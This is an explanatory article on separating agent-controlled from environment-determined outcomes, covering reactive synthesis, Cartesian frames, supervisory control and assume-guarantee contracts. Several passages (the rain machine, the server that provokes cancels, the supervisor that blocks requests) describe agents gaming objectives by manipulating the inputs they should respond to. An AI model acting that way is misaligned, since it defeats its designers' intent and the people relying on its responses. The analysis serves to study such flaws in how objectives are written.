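# Separating what an agent controls from what its environment decides when setting objectives

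## Background: agents, environments and specifications

An objective for an automated system describes which outcomes count as success. Those outcomes usually depend partly on things the system does not control. A traffic light does not control when cars arrive, and a delivery robot does not control whether somebody has left a door open. Whoever writes the objective has to choose how it treats the part of the outcome determined by other people, other machines or chance. An agent may pursue its objective by any means available, including influencing its own inputs. An objective that ignores the division between agent and environment may therefore reward the agent for manipulating or suppressing inputs it should respond to, which is a concern in both circuit design and machine learning.

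Computer scientists who study *reactive synthesis* have developed exact terms for what an agent controls and what its environment decides. Reactive synthesis is the automatic construction of a program or circuit from a logical description of what it should do. A reactive system keeps interacting with its surroundings and never delivers a final answer. Finkbeiner's *Synthesis of Reactive Systems* gives hardware circuits, communication protocols and embedded controllers as typical cases.

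### Agents, environments and strategies

The *agent* is the party whose behaviour somebody is designing or judging. Synthesis papers mostly call it the system or the controller. The *environment* is everything else that affects the outcome, including other agents and chance. Suppose a server has one input signal, "request", which the environment switches on or off at each step, and one output signal, "grant", which the server switches on or off. The request signal is an *uncontrolled input*, which the server can observe and react to but cannot set.

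Time runs in steps, and the agent and the environment take turns within each step. In *Good-Enough Synthesis*, Almagor and Kupferman let the environment move first, so the server sees the current request before it decides on the current grant. Other authors reverse the order. This matters because a server that moves second can easily satisfy "grant exactly when there is a request", but a server that moves first cannot guarantee it. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008) note in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* that shifting every output in the requirement one step later is enough to translate between the two conventions.

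A *history* is the record of inputs and outputs so far. A *strategy* is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every history it may have observed. Since the rule fixes the agent's past outputs, Almagor and Kupferman can write it as a function from finite input sequences to outputs. Over three steps the server can face 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 input sequences, and a strategy gives an output for each. A short rule can be enough to do this. For example, "Grant now if there was a request one step ago" covers every input sequence and needs one bit of memory.

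If the exchange goes on forever, a strategy and an infinite sequence of inputs together produce one infinite history. An objective, or *specification*, is the set of infinite histories that are acceptable. The agent succeeds if the history it helps to produce belongs to this set. Success therefore depends only on the signals in the history, regardless of the agent's effort or what caused the signals.

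### Writing the objective down

Designers can't list infinite histories one by one, so they describe the set in a logic. They usually use linear temporal logic, which adds a few time operators to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if". Four of these time operators are enough for the server.

| Operator | Symbol | Meaning | On the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| next | X | true one step later | X grant: the server grants at the next step |
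| eventually | F | true now or at some later step | F grant: a grant comes sooner or later |
| always | G | true now and at every later step | G ¬grant: the server never grants |
| weak until | W | A W B: A stays true until B becomes true, or forever if B never does | ¬request W grant: no request arrives before the first grant |

The operators can be combined. For example, G F request, "always eventually a request", means that requests never stop coming. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) uses two versions of the server's obligation to its clients. The strict version is G(request → X grant), which requires a grant at the step immediately after every request. The lenient version is G(request → F grant), which requires a grant at some point after every request. If a request arrives at step 0 and the grant comes at step 2, the server satisfies the lenient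 version but violates the strict one.

The two promises differ in kind as well as in strictness. The strict one is a *safety* property, which requires that something bad never happens, while the lenient one is a *liveness* property, which requires that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985) made the distinction precise in *Defining Liveness*. A requirement is a safety property if every history that violates it reaches a step after which no continuation can satisfy it. It is a liveness property if every finite history has some continuation that satisfies it. One missed grant breaks the strict promise for good. A client who has waited a million steps under the lenient promise has no proof of a violation, because the grant may still come. Adding a deadline to the lenient promise, even one of a million steps, makes it a safety property.

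Many requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties, but Alpern and Schneider proved that every requirement is the intersection of one safety property and one liveness property. Given a requirement P, let S be the smallest safety property that contains it, and let L consist of P together with every history outside S. The histories in both S and L are exactly those in P. L is a liveness property because every finite history has a continuation in L. If some continuation lies in P, it is also in L; if none does, all continuations fall outside S and so are in L. For the server, "no request arrives before the first grant, and a grant does come" is the intersection of the safety property ¬request W grant and the liveness property F grant.

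These definitions concern what can still happen, without specifying who would have to make it happen. For example, "requests keep coming forever" is a liveness property, even though the server cannot produce requests.

### Satisfiable but not realizable

*Open Implication* (Greimel, Bloem and colleagues, 2008) uses the formula grant ↔ X request to show that even a simple specification can be impossible to implement. The formula requires the server's grant at the first step to equal the request signal one step later. For every sequence of requests there is a correct sequence of grants, in which the first grant copies the second request. But the server must choose its first grant before the second request arrives. The environment can then send no request if the server granted, or send one if it didn't, so every strategy fails on some input.

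A specification is *satisfiable* if at least one sequence of inputs and one sequence of outputs meet it together. It is *realizable* if a single strategy meets it whatever the environment does. The example passes even an intermediate test, that every input sequence has some matching output sequence, but it is still not realizable. The intermediate test puts "for every input sequence" before "there is an output sequence", so the output can depend on the whole future. Realizability reverses the order of the quantifiers and requires one strategy that works for every input sequence without seeing future inputs.

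Greimel and colleagues credit Roni Rosner with distinguishing two reasons a specification may be unrealizable. The first is that, for some input sequence, no output sequence satisfies the specification. G F request is an example, because the server cannot satisfy it if the clients send no requests. The second is that it requires clairvoyance, meaning knowledge of future inputs, as in the copying example.

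Because a component cannot foresee its inputs, guaranteeing one requirement can also force it to meet another that does not logically follow. Greimel and colleagues describe a component from a verification project at STMicroelectronics, a chip maker, that receives requests and sends acknowledgments. One requirement was that the totals of requests and acknowledgments are equal from some time on. Another was that acknowledgments never outnumber requests. The first does not logically imply the second, because a component could acknowledge early and a matching request could arrive afterwards. But no component can count on that request, so it can guarantee the first requirement only by waiting for each request before acknowledging it, which also meets the second.

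Abadi, Lamport and Wolper give a more general diagnosis in *Realizable and Unrealizable Specifications of Reactive Systems*: a specification is unrealizable exactly when it constrains the environment. A safety property constrains the environment if there is some course of events in which the environment violates it. It is harder to tell whether a liveness property constrains the agent or the environment, so Abadi and colleagues used infinite games between the two. The agent wins a play if the resulting history satisfies the specification, and the specification is realizable if the agent has a winning strategy.

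For any specification that temporal logic can express, one of the two players has a winning strategy. An unrealizable specification therefore has a *counter-strategy*, which Alur, Moarref and Topcu define in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* as a strategy by which the environment can falsify the specification however the agent plays. In the copying example, the counter-strategy is to send a request at the second step if and only if the server withheld the first grant. The server fails even if it knows this rule in advance, although it could succeed if it knew a fixed list of future requests.

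Treating the environment as an opponent is a way to require a strategy that works in every case, even if no one believes the environment is hostile.

### From Church's problem to open systems

The logician Alonzo Church posed the synthesis problem at a summer institute in 1957, and his paper appeared as Church (1960), *Applications of recursive arithmetic to the problem of circuit synthesis*. As reproduced in *Synthesis of Infinite State Systems* (2025), the task is to take a requirement stated in a suitable logic and find a circuit that satisfies it, or determine that none exists. J. Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber solved the problem for finite-state circuits in 1969 by treating it as a game in which one player picks the inputs and the other answers with outputs. Michael Rabin gave a second solution using automata that read infinite trees. Both methods were far too slow to use because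 they had to translate the logic of the time into automata, and the complexity of that translation outgrows every tower of exponentials of fixed height.

Amir Pnueli's introduction of temporal logic for reactive systems made synthesis more manageable and revived interest in it in the 1980s. For a while, though, researchers left out the environment. According to Pnueli's *Verification and Synthesis of Reactive Programs* (2006), Pierre Wolper and Allen Emerson both concluded around 1981 that a specification is realizable if and only if it is satisfiable, and both derived a program from a satisfying history. Such a program is acceptable only if the environment cooperates fully, because its author has in effect chosen the environment's requests as well as the program's grants. Abadi and colleagues, including Wolper, later remarked that this early work avoided the issue by dealing only with closed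 systems, which have no environment.

This was an early case of an objective that assigned the environment's choices to the agent. The resulting program was merely fragile: it had no answer to requests outside the script, but it did not manipulate its clients. Manipulation also requires that the agent have some influence over its inputs and that using this influence help it meet its objective.

Pnueli and Rosner reintroduced the environment in 1989 by requiring the specification to hold against every possible environment. Their predecessors had searched for a single satisfying history, but they searched for a tree of histories that branches on every possible input. The worst-case running time is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, because turning the formula into an automaton adds one exponential and making that automaton deterministic adds another. Several people reached the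 idea of realizability at about the same time. In a note on the paper by Abadi and colleagues, Lamport says that Wolper had come to it independently and that Abadi remembered taking the word from intuitionistic logic.

### Why designers add assumptions

Some reasonable specifications are unrealizable because no agent can satisfy them in every environment. Chatterjee and colleagues found an example while specifying hardware. In it, the server has a second input, "cancel", and must meet two requirements. It must eventually grant every request, starting from the next step, and it must keep the grant signal low in the step after any cancel or grant. If the environment sends cancel at every step, the server cannot meet both requirements once a request has arrived. The specification is therefore unrealizable, even though no designer expects clients to cancel forever. According to Alur and colleagues,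 this is typical because designers start with only a rough model of the environment and easily leave out assumptions they take for granted.

To fix this, the designer writes the expectation down as an *assumption*, a condition on what the environment will do, next to the *guarantee*, the condition that the agent must meet in return. The assumption "the environment never cancels" makes the server's task possible, but a server built on it could ignore the cancel signal. "Cancel is low infinitely often" restricts clients even when nobody is waiting. "After every request, cancel is low at that step or some later one" is too weak if the server has to set its output before it reads the input. The environment can send a request with cancel low, which already satisfies the assumption. If the server does not grant at the next step, the environment cancels from then on. If the server does grant, the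 environment sends a second request with cancel low at that same step and then cancels forever, so the second request goes unanswered. Requiring cancel to be low at some point strictly after each request makes the specification realizable. Chatterjee and colleagues looked for assumptions that restrict only the environment, and as little as possible, and found that a unique weakest one need not exist.

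Other assumptions concern how the agent and environment take turns. In the model of Abadi and colleagues, the environment may act at any time, so an unbroken stream of environment actions can keep the agent from ever moving. Even "the register eventually equals 1" is therefore unrealizable, and the designer has to assume that the agent gets a turn.

The standard way of joining the two conditions is an implication: *assumption implies guarantee*. Lamport's note on Lamport and Abadi (1993), *Composing Specifications*, gives it as "E implies M", with E for what the designer assumes of the environment. Bloem and colleagues write out a full example for the server:

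(G F request ∧ G(request → X(¬request W grant))) → G(request → X grant)

The part of the formula before the main arrow is the assumption that requests keep coming and that, after each request, no new one arrives until there has been a grant. The part after the arrow is the strict guarantee of a grant at the next step. A history violates the whole formula only if the assumption holds and the guarantee fails. Here the server could meet the guarantee without any assumption, by granting one step after each request. Adding an assumption enlarges the set of strategies that count as correct, and some of the added strategies are undesirable.

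Writing specifications as implications of this form also made synthesis practical. *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011) studies the class GR(1), where the core of the specification requires that if certain conditions each hold infinitely often, then certain others do too. With m assumptions, n guarantees and N states, the algorithm needs on the order of m·n·N² symbolic steps, each handling a whole set of states at once. This was efficient enough to construct an arbiter for an industrial bus, the component that decides which device may use a shared connection. *Natural Synthesis* (2026), in which large reasoning models outperform dedicated synthesis tools, still treats assumptions implying guarantees as the typical format. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026), on the synthesis of robot supervisors, likewise calls a specification realizable if the controller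 can enforce the guarantees for all environment behaviours that satisfy the assumptions.

Such a formula states what the server must do and what it may expect, but it leaves several questions open. What can be required of the server when clients, other machines or chance decide part of the outcome? Who is responsible if a request goes unserved: the server, the client who kept cancelling, or the designer who assumed that no client would? And when does the server gain by influencing requests that it should only respond to?

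## Defining what an agent controls

Reactive synthesis starts from a list of signals already divided between the agent and the environment. Outside circuit design, there is often no such list. Whether a person stays dry depends on both the weather and whether they carry an umbrella, so neither the person nor the environment fully controls the outcome. Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a way to derive the division from the options available to each side.

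### Options and worlds

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) defines a *Cartesian frame* as a set A of agent options, a set E of environment options, and a function that assigns a possible world to each pairing of an agent option with an environment option. A small frame can be written as a matrix, with a row for each agent option, a column for each environment option and the resulting world in each cell. A later paper with the same title (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) describes a frame as a generalised decision matrix. An option can be a single act or a complete strategy for an endless interaction. An *outcome* S is a set of worlds, such as all the worlds in which it rains.

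Garrabrant then defines four properties of an outcome S:

- S is *ensurable* if some row lies entirely inside S. The agent can then bring S about whatever the environment does.
- S is *preventable* if some row lies entirely outside S.
- S is *controllable* if it is both ensurable and preventable.
- S is *observable* if the agent can make its behaviour depend on S in every possible way. For any two options a₀ and a₁, it must also have an option that gives the same result as a₀ in every column where its own result is in S, and the same result as a₁ in every other column.

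The first definition matches realizability in synthesis. If the rows are the server's strategies, the columns are the infinite sequences of requests, and S is the set of histories that meet a specification, then the specification is realizable exactly when S is ensurable.

### An agent with an umbrella

Garrabrant's main example has four worlds: ur (umbrella and rain), us (umbrella and sun), nr (no umbrella and rain) and ns (no umbrella and sun). The first four rows below come from that example, and the fifth adds a machine that always produces rain. The columns show what the weather would be if the agent left it alone.

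| Agent option | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| 1. always carry the umbrella | ur | us |
| 2. never carry it | nr | ns |
| 3. carry it only in rain | ur | ns |
| 4. carry it only in sun | nr | us |
| 5. make it rain and carry it | ur | ur |

An agent that must decide without seeing the weather has only the first two rows. It controls whether it carries the umbrella, because row 1 ensures {ur, us} and row 2 prevents it. It does not control the rain, because both rows contain one rainy world and one sunny world. It cannot observe the rain either, because it lacks row 3, the option that matches row 1 in rain and row 2 in sun. Its only observable outcomes are the trivial ones, the empty set and the set of all worlds.

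An agent that sees the weather first has rows 1 to 4. Rain, {ur, nr}, is now observable, and so is sun. The agent also gains control of {ur, ns}, in which the umbrella matches the weather, and its opposite, {nr, us}.

With the rain machine, the agent has all five rows. It can now ensure rain with row 5, but it cannot prevent rain, because every cell in the first column is rainy. It has also lost the ability to observe rain. An agent that could observe rain could adopt the rule "if it rains, act as in row 1; otherwise act as in row 5". Suppose the weather left alone would be sunny. If it rains, the agent must act as in row 1, which gives sun. If it is sunny, the agent must act as in row 5, which gives rain, so no option can follow this rule.

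Four worlds make 16 possible outcomes, which divide as follows.

| Agent | Controllable | Observable | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| cannot see the weather (rows 1–2) | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| sees the weather (rows 1–4) | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| sees the weather and can make it rain (rows 1–5) | 6 | 2 | 8 |

In Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020), giving an agent more options can only increase what it can control, but can reduce what it can observe. Removing options from the environment can only increase both.

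### Why nothing is both controllable and observable

The contradiction in the rain-machine example leads to a general theorem that no outcome is both controllable and observable if the environment has at least one option.

Suppose S is both, and pick any column e. Since S is preventable, some option a₀ gives a world outside S in column e. Since S is ensurable, some option a₁ gives a world inside S there. Since S is observable, the agent also has an option a that copies a₀ wherever a's own result is in S and copies a₁ wherever it is not. If a gives a world in S in column e, that world is the result of a₀, which is outside S. If a gives a world outside S, that world is the result of a₁, which is inside S. Both cases are impossible, so S cannot be both. ∎

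The proof needs only one column that contains worlds both inside and outside S. For an outcome to be observable, the environment alone must therefore determine it, so that every column lies entirely inside S or entirely outside it. This condition is not sufficient, because the environment alone determines whether it rains for the agent with two rows, yet that agent cannot respond to the rain.

*Controllables and Observables, Revisited* (Garrabrant, 2020) gives a second proof. If an agent can observe S, it is equivalent to a pair of agents, one that chooses what to do if S holds and one that chooses what to do if it does not. The agent that sees the weather is such a pair. One member chooses between umbrella and no umbrella for rain, the other does the same for sun, and the four combinations of their choices are rows 1 to 4. If the pair could ensure S, there could be no columns outside S,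 so the second member would have no environment. If the pair could also prevent S, the first member would have no environment either, and the original matrix would have no columns. A designer can therefore write separate instructions for each case of an observable outcome, knowing that neither set can change which case arises.

Garrabrant uses "observe" to describe what an agent can condition its choices on, rather than what it can look up, as in everyday usage. An agent with a single option observes every outcome, because it has no two different options to choose between. An agent that decides everything, including the weather, observes only the trivial outcomes.

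Control theorists also use "observable" and "controllable" differently. A factory controller can see a machine start and can also stop it from starting, so they may apply both words to the same event. This is consistent with the theorem, because the controller observes past starts and prevents future ones. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* takes the theorem as a hint that the facts an agent can observe come earlier in time than those it can control.

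### Mixed outcomes

The agent and its environment both influence many of the outcomes that are neither controllable nor observable. Staying dry, for example, is the set {ur, us, ns}. The agent that sees the weather can ensure this outcome by carrying the umbrella but cannot prevent it, because it cannot get wet in the sun. The agent can prevent the outcome of carrying an umbrella in the rain, {ur}, but cannot ensure it.

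If an objective depends only on an observable outcome, every option does equally well in any given column, so the agent gains nothing by trying to change the outcome. But objectives usually depend on the input and the response together, which is safe only as long as the agent cannot affect the input.

Suppose a designer wants the agent to respond to the weather and writes the objective as "the umbrella matches the weather", {ur, ns}. Without the rain machine, only row 3, the behaviour the designer had in mind, ensures this. With the machine, row 5 also ensures it, by making it rain every day. The objective doesn't favour either row, and any small penalty for checking the weather would favour row 5. If the objective instead rewards each day the agent carries an umbrella in the rain, row 5 is strictly better whenever the day would have been sunny. The agent then manipulates the input it was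 meant to respond to, because rain has changed from an observable outcome into a mixed one while the wording of the objective has stayed the same.

A coarse description of the worlds can hide the problem. Garrabrant and colleagues model a coarser description as a function that merges several detailed worlds into one. In their example, a description may include what Amy had for lunch but not the colour of her socks. Suppose the designer records only "wet" and "dry". Rows 1, 3 and 5 all become "dry, dry". Garrabrant and colleagues treat rows with identical entries as the same act, so making it rain becomes the same act as carrying an umbrella. An objective written in terms of wet and dry cannot penalise the rain machine, because using the machine makes no difference to the worlds as described.

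The designer can respond by removing rows, which restricts the agent to a subset of its options. Garrabrant and colleagues call this *committing*. If the agent commits to rows 1 to 4, rain becomes observable again. In practice, the designer has to take the machine away or reliably forbid its use, which requires knowing that the machine exists.

### The meteor

Garrabrant's third example returns to the agent that sees the weather and has no rain machine, and adds an environment option in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born. This option adds a third column to the matrix, with the world m in all four rows.

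This agent controls nothing because every row contains m. It cannot prevent any outcome that includes m or ensure any outcome that excludes m. It cannot even control whether it carries the umbrella, because it cannot guarantee doing so in a world where it was never born. Under a strict reading of the definition, any machine that can lose power before it acts also controls nothing, so most everyday claims that a system controls something rely on an unstated assumption.

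*Assuming* makes the assumption explicit by deleting columns, just as committing deletes rows. Deleting the meteor column restores the earlier matrix with four rows and two columns, so the agent again has its four controllable outcomes.

The agent can also keep the column and aim for a weaker outcome. In the full matrix, row 1 ensures {ur, us, m}, which means "if there is no meteor, the agent carries an umbrella". Synthesis papers use this implication in the form *assumption implies guarantee*. When the agent has no influence over meteors, deleting the column and using the implication lead to the same choice of row. They differ if the agent has an option that causes a meteor strike. That option satisfies the implication without any umbrella, and deleting columns does not rule out the strike, because the option gives m in every column that remains. Assuming restricts only the environment,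 so it can exclude an event only where the environment alone decides it.

### Events that a supervisor cannot disable

Peter Ramadge and W. Murray Wonham developed a different account of control in the 1980s for systems such as factories and communication networks. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) describes a system by the sequences of events it can generate. One example is a machine that is idle, working or down. It can start work, finish, break down while working, and return to idle after a repair.

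The agent in this theory is a *supervisor*, which watches events and decides which ones to allow next. *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018) explains that the supervisor can disable *controllable* events but cannot directly disable *uncontrollable* ones, which may occur whenever the system's current state allows them. For example, a supervisor might be able to stop a machine from starting but not from breaking down.

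"Controllable" has a weaker meaning in supervisory control theory than in Garrabrant's definition, because the supervisor can prevent a controllable event but may be unable to make it happen. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (2024) adds events that the supervisor can force, which can pre-empt uncontrollable ones.

Let L be the set of event sequences that the system can generate, and K the set that a designer wants to allow, where both include every beginning of each sequence they contain. K is controllable if, for every sequence s in K and every uncontrollable event σ,

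if sσ is in L, then sσ is in K.

*Controllable Sublanguages* states that if the system accepts an uncontrollable event after a permitted sequence, the supervised system must accept it too. A designer who wants no breakdowns might let K contain every sequence without a breakdown. This K fails the test because "start" is in K and a breakdown can follow it, but "start, breakdown" is not in K.

A breakdown can occur only while the machine is working, so the supervisor can still guarantee that none happens by disabling "start" and leaving the machine idle forever. In general, a supervisor can avoid an uncontrollable event if it can disable the events that lead to the states where that event can occur. In Garrabrant's terms, "no breakdown ever" is a mixed outcome, which the supervisor can ensure but cannot prevent.

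Wonham and colleagues note that disabling every controllable event often meets a specification trivially, so the theory's goal is to find the supervisor that restricts the system least. There is always a unique largest controllable set of sequences within the designer's K. For the machine that must never break down, even the least restrictive supervisor allows no work. Ramadge and Wonham also define a *nonblocking* system as one in which every partial sequence can still lead to a completed task. In their example the idle state counts as completed, so a machine that never starts is also nonblocking.

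Another of their examples has two users who share a resource. Each user is idle, requesting or using, which makes nine joint states. The designer requires that they never use the resource at the same time. If the supervisor can disable the step from requesting to using, it can make one user wait while the other uses the resource, and eight of the nine states remain available. Now suppose a second supervisor can block requests but cannot stop a user who has made one from using the resource. It has to refuse every request unless the other user is idle, which leaves five states. The second supervisor does better on a count of waiting requests, because it blocks the requests that would otherwise have to wait.

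Both supervisors have the same requirement and differ only in the events they can disable. Labelling every event as controllable or uncontrollable is therefore not enough to protect an input. The supervisor may block requests if the designer labels them as controllable, and may still avoid the states in which users make them if the designer labels them as uncontrollable. The theory also requires supervisors to be *non-conflicting*, meaning that the system and the supervisor can always still meet their liveness requirements (Schmuck, Moor and Majumdar, 2017, *On the Relation between Reactive Synthesis and Supervisory Control of Non-Terminating Processes*).

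### No sharp line between agent and world

All of these definitions assume that somebody has already separated the agent from its environment. Researchers who study *embedded agency*, in which an agent is part of the world it acts on, object that no such separation exists in nature. Rohin Shah's summary of their work in the Alignment Newsletter says there is "no clean, sharp dividing line between an agent and its environment". For example, a robot's processor sits inside the room that the robot rearranges. It can overheat, and the robot might be able to replace it. Garrabrant accepts the objection. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* notes that Garrabrant and Abram Demski had criticised AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, for being as separate from its world as a Cartesian soul.

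Garrabrant replies that a frame is one of many permissible ways to divide the same set of worlds, and that each is an approximation with known limits. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a corporation, which is a single agent in one frame, while in another its sales department is the agent and the rest of the corporation belongs to the environment. The four umbrella worlds also allow several divisions, and whether the agent controls the rain depends on which one is used. If the person and the weather together form the agent, all 14 non-trivial outcomes are controllable. If both belong to the environment and the agent is a bystander with a single option, all 14 are observable.

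The definitions also make some boundary questions less important. For example, *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* asks whether a speaker's output is the movement of the mouth or the words. The theory does not require an answer, because an agent that can ensure an outcome can also ensure everything that follows from it.

This answers the objection for describing an agent, but someone writing an objective still has to pick a frame. For example, a delivery robot might take orders from a dispatcher. If the agent is the robot, the orders are inputs, and tampering with them is manipulation. If the agent is the whole delivery company, the orders are internal messages that the company may change as it likes. Both frames are legitimate, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one, so the designer has to make a judgement about authority by deciding which choices should remain with the dispatcher.

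The designer also has to list the agent's options correctly. If the rain machine is missing from the list, rain counts as observable in the designer's matrix even though the real agent can change it. This is a particular risk with agents that discover new options after the designer has written their objective.

Frames also don't measure how much influence an agent has. A rain machine that works 99 times in 100 and one that works once in 100 both make rain a mixed outcome, and neither lets the agent ensure anything it could not already ensure. Garrabrant and colleagues leave adding probabilities to future work. Frames don't include preferences either, so a frame can show that an agent is able to change an input but not whether the agent would gain by doing so. Causal definitions of influence address that question.

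## Assume-guarantee contracts

A Cartesian frame records what each side can do, but not its obligations to the other. Engineers have to settle these obligations when different companies build the parts of one system. *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone, 2007) describes how aerospace and car manufacturers came to buy entire subsystems from suppliers, and how they then discovered errors late and expensively, when they put the subsystems together.

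An *assume-guarantee contract* divides a requirement into an assumption, which the environment must satisfy, and a guarantee, which the agent must satisfy if the assumption holds. Contract theorists call the agent a *component*. They took the idea from Bertrand Meyer's programming language Eiffel, in which the caller of a routine must meet its precondition and the routine must then meet its postcondition.

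### One contract worked through

The server again has two inputs, request and cancel, and one output, grant. Each history lasts a single step, which keeps the sets small. In that step, the server reads both inputs before it sets the output. It must give a grant if there is a request and must not give one if there is a cancel. No output can meet both requirements if a request and a cancel arrive together, so the designer assumes that they never do.

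| Inputs | Allowed by the assumption A? | Outputs allowed by the guarantee G | Outputs allowed after saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | yes | grant or no grant | grant or no grant |
| cancel only | yes | no grant | no grant |
| request only | yes | grant | grant |
| both | no | none | grant or no grant |

There are eight possible histories, of which A contains six and G contains four. Write B for the set of histories that the component allows and Env for the set that the environment allows. Together they can produce only the histories in B ∩ Env. An environment is valid if Env ⊆ A. A component *satisfies* the contract if

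B ∩ A ⊆ G.

*Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2023) expresses the same condition as a requirement that the component meet the guarantee alongside every valid environment. Four of the 16 possible server rules satisfy the contract. Under all four, the server grants when it receives only a request and withholds the grant when it receives only a cancel. The rules differ only in the first and last rows.

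The component's behavior outside A does not affect whether it satisfies the contract, so the designer can add every history outside A to the guarantee, replacing G with G ∪ ¬A. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) defines this operation, called *saturation*, as one that changes neither the components nor the environments that fit the contract. The server's saturated guarantee has six histories. Saturation also makes explicit that the server has no obligations under the contract once the client breaks the assumption.

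One contract *refines* another if it has a weaker assumption and a stronger guarantee. For saturated contracts, (A′, G′) refines (A, G) if A′ ⊇ A and G′ ⊆ G. For example, a supplier's contract might have no assumption and guarantee that the server grants exactly when there is a request and no cancel. This contract refines the original one, so the supplier's server can replace any server built to the original. The comparison works only after saturation, because the supplier's guarantee contains a history in which both inputs arrive and the original G does not.

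Two further checks apply to the contract itself before anyone builds a component. Benveniste and colleagues divide the signals into those the component controls and those it does not. They call a set of histories *receptive* to certain signals if every sequence of values for those signals occurs in some history in the set. A contract is *consistent* if its saturated guarantee is receptive to the uncontrolled signals, and *compatible* if its assumption is receptive to the controlled ones. In the more general terms of *Contract Theories* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2015), a consistent contract has at least one component and a compatible one has at least one environment.

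The server's contract is consistent, because every row of the table allows some output after saturation, and compatible, because A does not restrict the grant. Without the assumption, the last row would allow no output and the contract would be inconsistent. If the designer instead assumed that the server never grants, the contract would be incompatible, because no environment can stop the server from granting.

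Components can also discharge each other's assumptions. The composition of two saturated contracts has the guarantee G₁ ∩ G₂ and the assumption

(A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂).

This is the weakest assumption that, combined with either component's guarantee, satisfies the other component's assumption. Suppose a client guarantees, with no assumption of its own, that it never sends a request and a cancel together. That guarantee is the same as the server's assumption A. Composing the two contracts gives an assumption that contains all eight histories and a guarantee that contains exactly the four in G, so the client and server together meet the original requirement unconditionally.

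The calculation also runs backwards. Given a contract for the whole system and one for a known part, the *quotient* is the least demanding contract for the missing part. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026), which treats delegation as a quotient, credits the formula to Incer Romeo and colleagues (2018):

(A₁ ∩ G₂, (G₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(A₁ ∩ G₂)).

If the first contract is the whole requirement and the second is the client's promise, the result is (A, G ∪ ¬A), the server's saturated contract. The requirement and the client's promise thus determine the division between assumption and guarantee.

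### When the guarantee fails first

In longer histories, the order of events matters. Lamport and Abadi first specified a component as the implication E ⇒ M, where E is the assumption and M is the guarantee. This is the saturated guarantee in logical notation. In a later note on that work, Lamport described the flaw that this implication accepts histories in which the system breaks its guarantee before the environment breaks its assumption.

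Let E be "the client never cancels" and M be "a grant comes one step after every request". The following history shows the problem.

| Step | What happens | E so far | M so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | request | kept | kept |
| 2 | no grant | kept | broken |
| 3 | cancel | broken | broken |
| 4 onwards | nothing | broken | broken |

The cancel at step 3 makes E false of the history as a whole, so E ⇒ M is true of it, even though the server had already failed to give the grant at step 2.

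The two authors first dealt with this by taking only the *realizable part* of the formula, meaning the histories that some correct implementation could produce. Lamport's note calls the introduction of an explicit operator for this a mistake. Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, strengthened the formula instead, so that M must hold at least one step longer than E. A history satisfies the new form if E ⇒ M is true of it and, for every n ≥ 0,

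if E holds for the first n steps, then M holds for the first n + 1 steps.

Here a condition holds for the first n steps if some continuation of those steps satisfies it. For n = 0, M has to hold for step 1 of the history above, and it does. For n = 1, E holds for step 1, so M has to hold for the first two steps. It does not, so the new form rejects the history.

In the next history, the failures occur in the reverse order. At step 2 the server grants as it should, but the client cancels and also sends another request. At step 3 the server gives no grant. E holds for only one step and M for two, so the new form accepts this history, as does E ⇒ M.

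In *Open Systems in TLA* (1994), Abadi and Lamport also consider an intermediate form, in which M must hold at least as long as E. This form rejects the history in the table but would accept one in which the missed grant and the cancel both occur at step 2. They argue that all three forms allow the same implementations. A server could exploit E ⇒ M only by predicting at step 2 that the client was about to cancel, and the intermediate form only by reacting to a cancel within the same step. They chose the third form because it gives simpler rules for combining components.

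The argument relies on the premise that a system cannot predict its environment because it does not control it. But a server that can provoke a cancel does not need to predict one, because it can miss the grant and then provoke the client into cancelling. The new form rules out that sequence, but a server can still satisfy it by provoking the cancel first and withholding grants afterwards.

### Two components that rely on each other

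Each component of a system is part of the others' environment, so their contracts can depend on one another in a circle. *Composing Specifications* illustrates this with two systems joined by a wire in each direction:

- System 1 guarantees that it never sends a 1, assuming that it never receives a 2.
- System 2 guarantees that it never sends a 2, assuming that it never receives a 1.

Each system's guarantee is the other's assumption, so M₂ implies M₁ and M₁ implies M₂. These two implications do not logically entail that neither system ever sends its number, because both are also true if both guarantees fail.

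The conclusion is nevertheless correct for real components, because whichever system sent its number first would break its guarantee while its assumption still held. The one-step-longer form turns this into a proof by induction. Neither assumption has been broken before the first step, so both guarantees must hold for step 1. Each guarantee that holds at step 1 preserves the other system's assumption, so both guarantees must hold for step 2, and so on. The intermediate form does not support this induction, because an assumption that holds for n steps would only imply a guarantee for the same n steps, and both systems could fail together at the next.

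Replacing "never" with "eventually" breaks the argument. System 1 now guarantees that it will eventually send a 1, assuming that it eventually receives a 2, and system 2 guarantees the reverse. Suppose each waits for the other's number before sending its own. Each meets its specification, because it sends its number whenever the other's arrives. Once connected, however, both wait forever and neither number is sent, the kind of failure Abadi and Lamport call "sins of omission". The induction worked by ruling out a first violation, but both guarantees are now liveness properties, so no step counts as the first violation.

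Deadlines would make the argument valid again. If each system promises to send its number by step 10, assuming that it receives the other's by step 10, then a system that waits for the other's number before sending its own would violate its specification, because that number might arrive at step 10 itself, leaving no time to reply.

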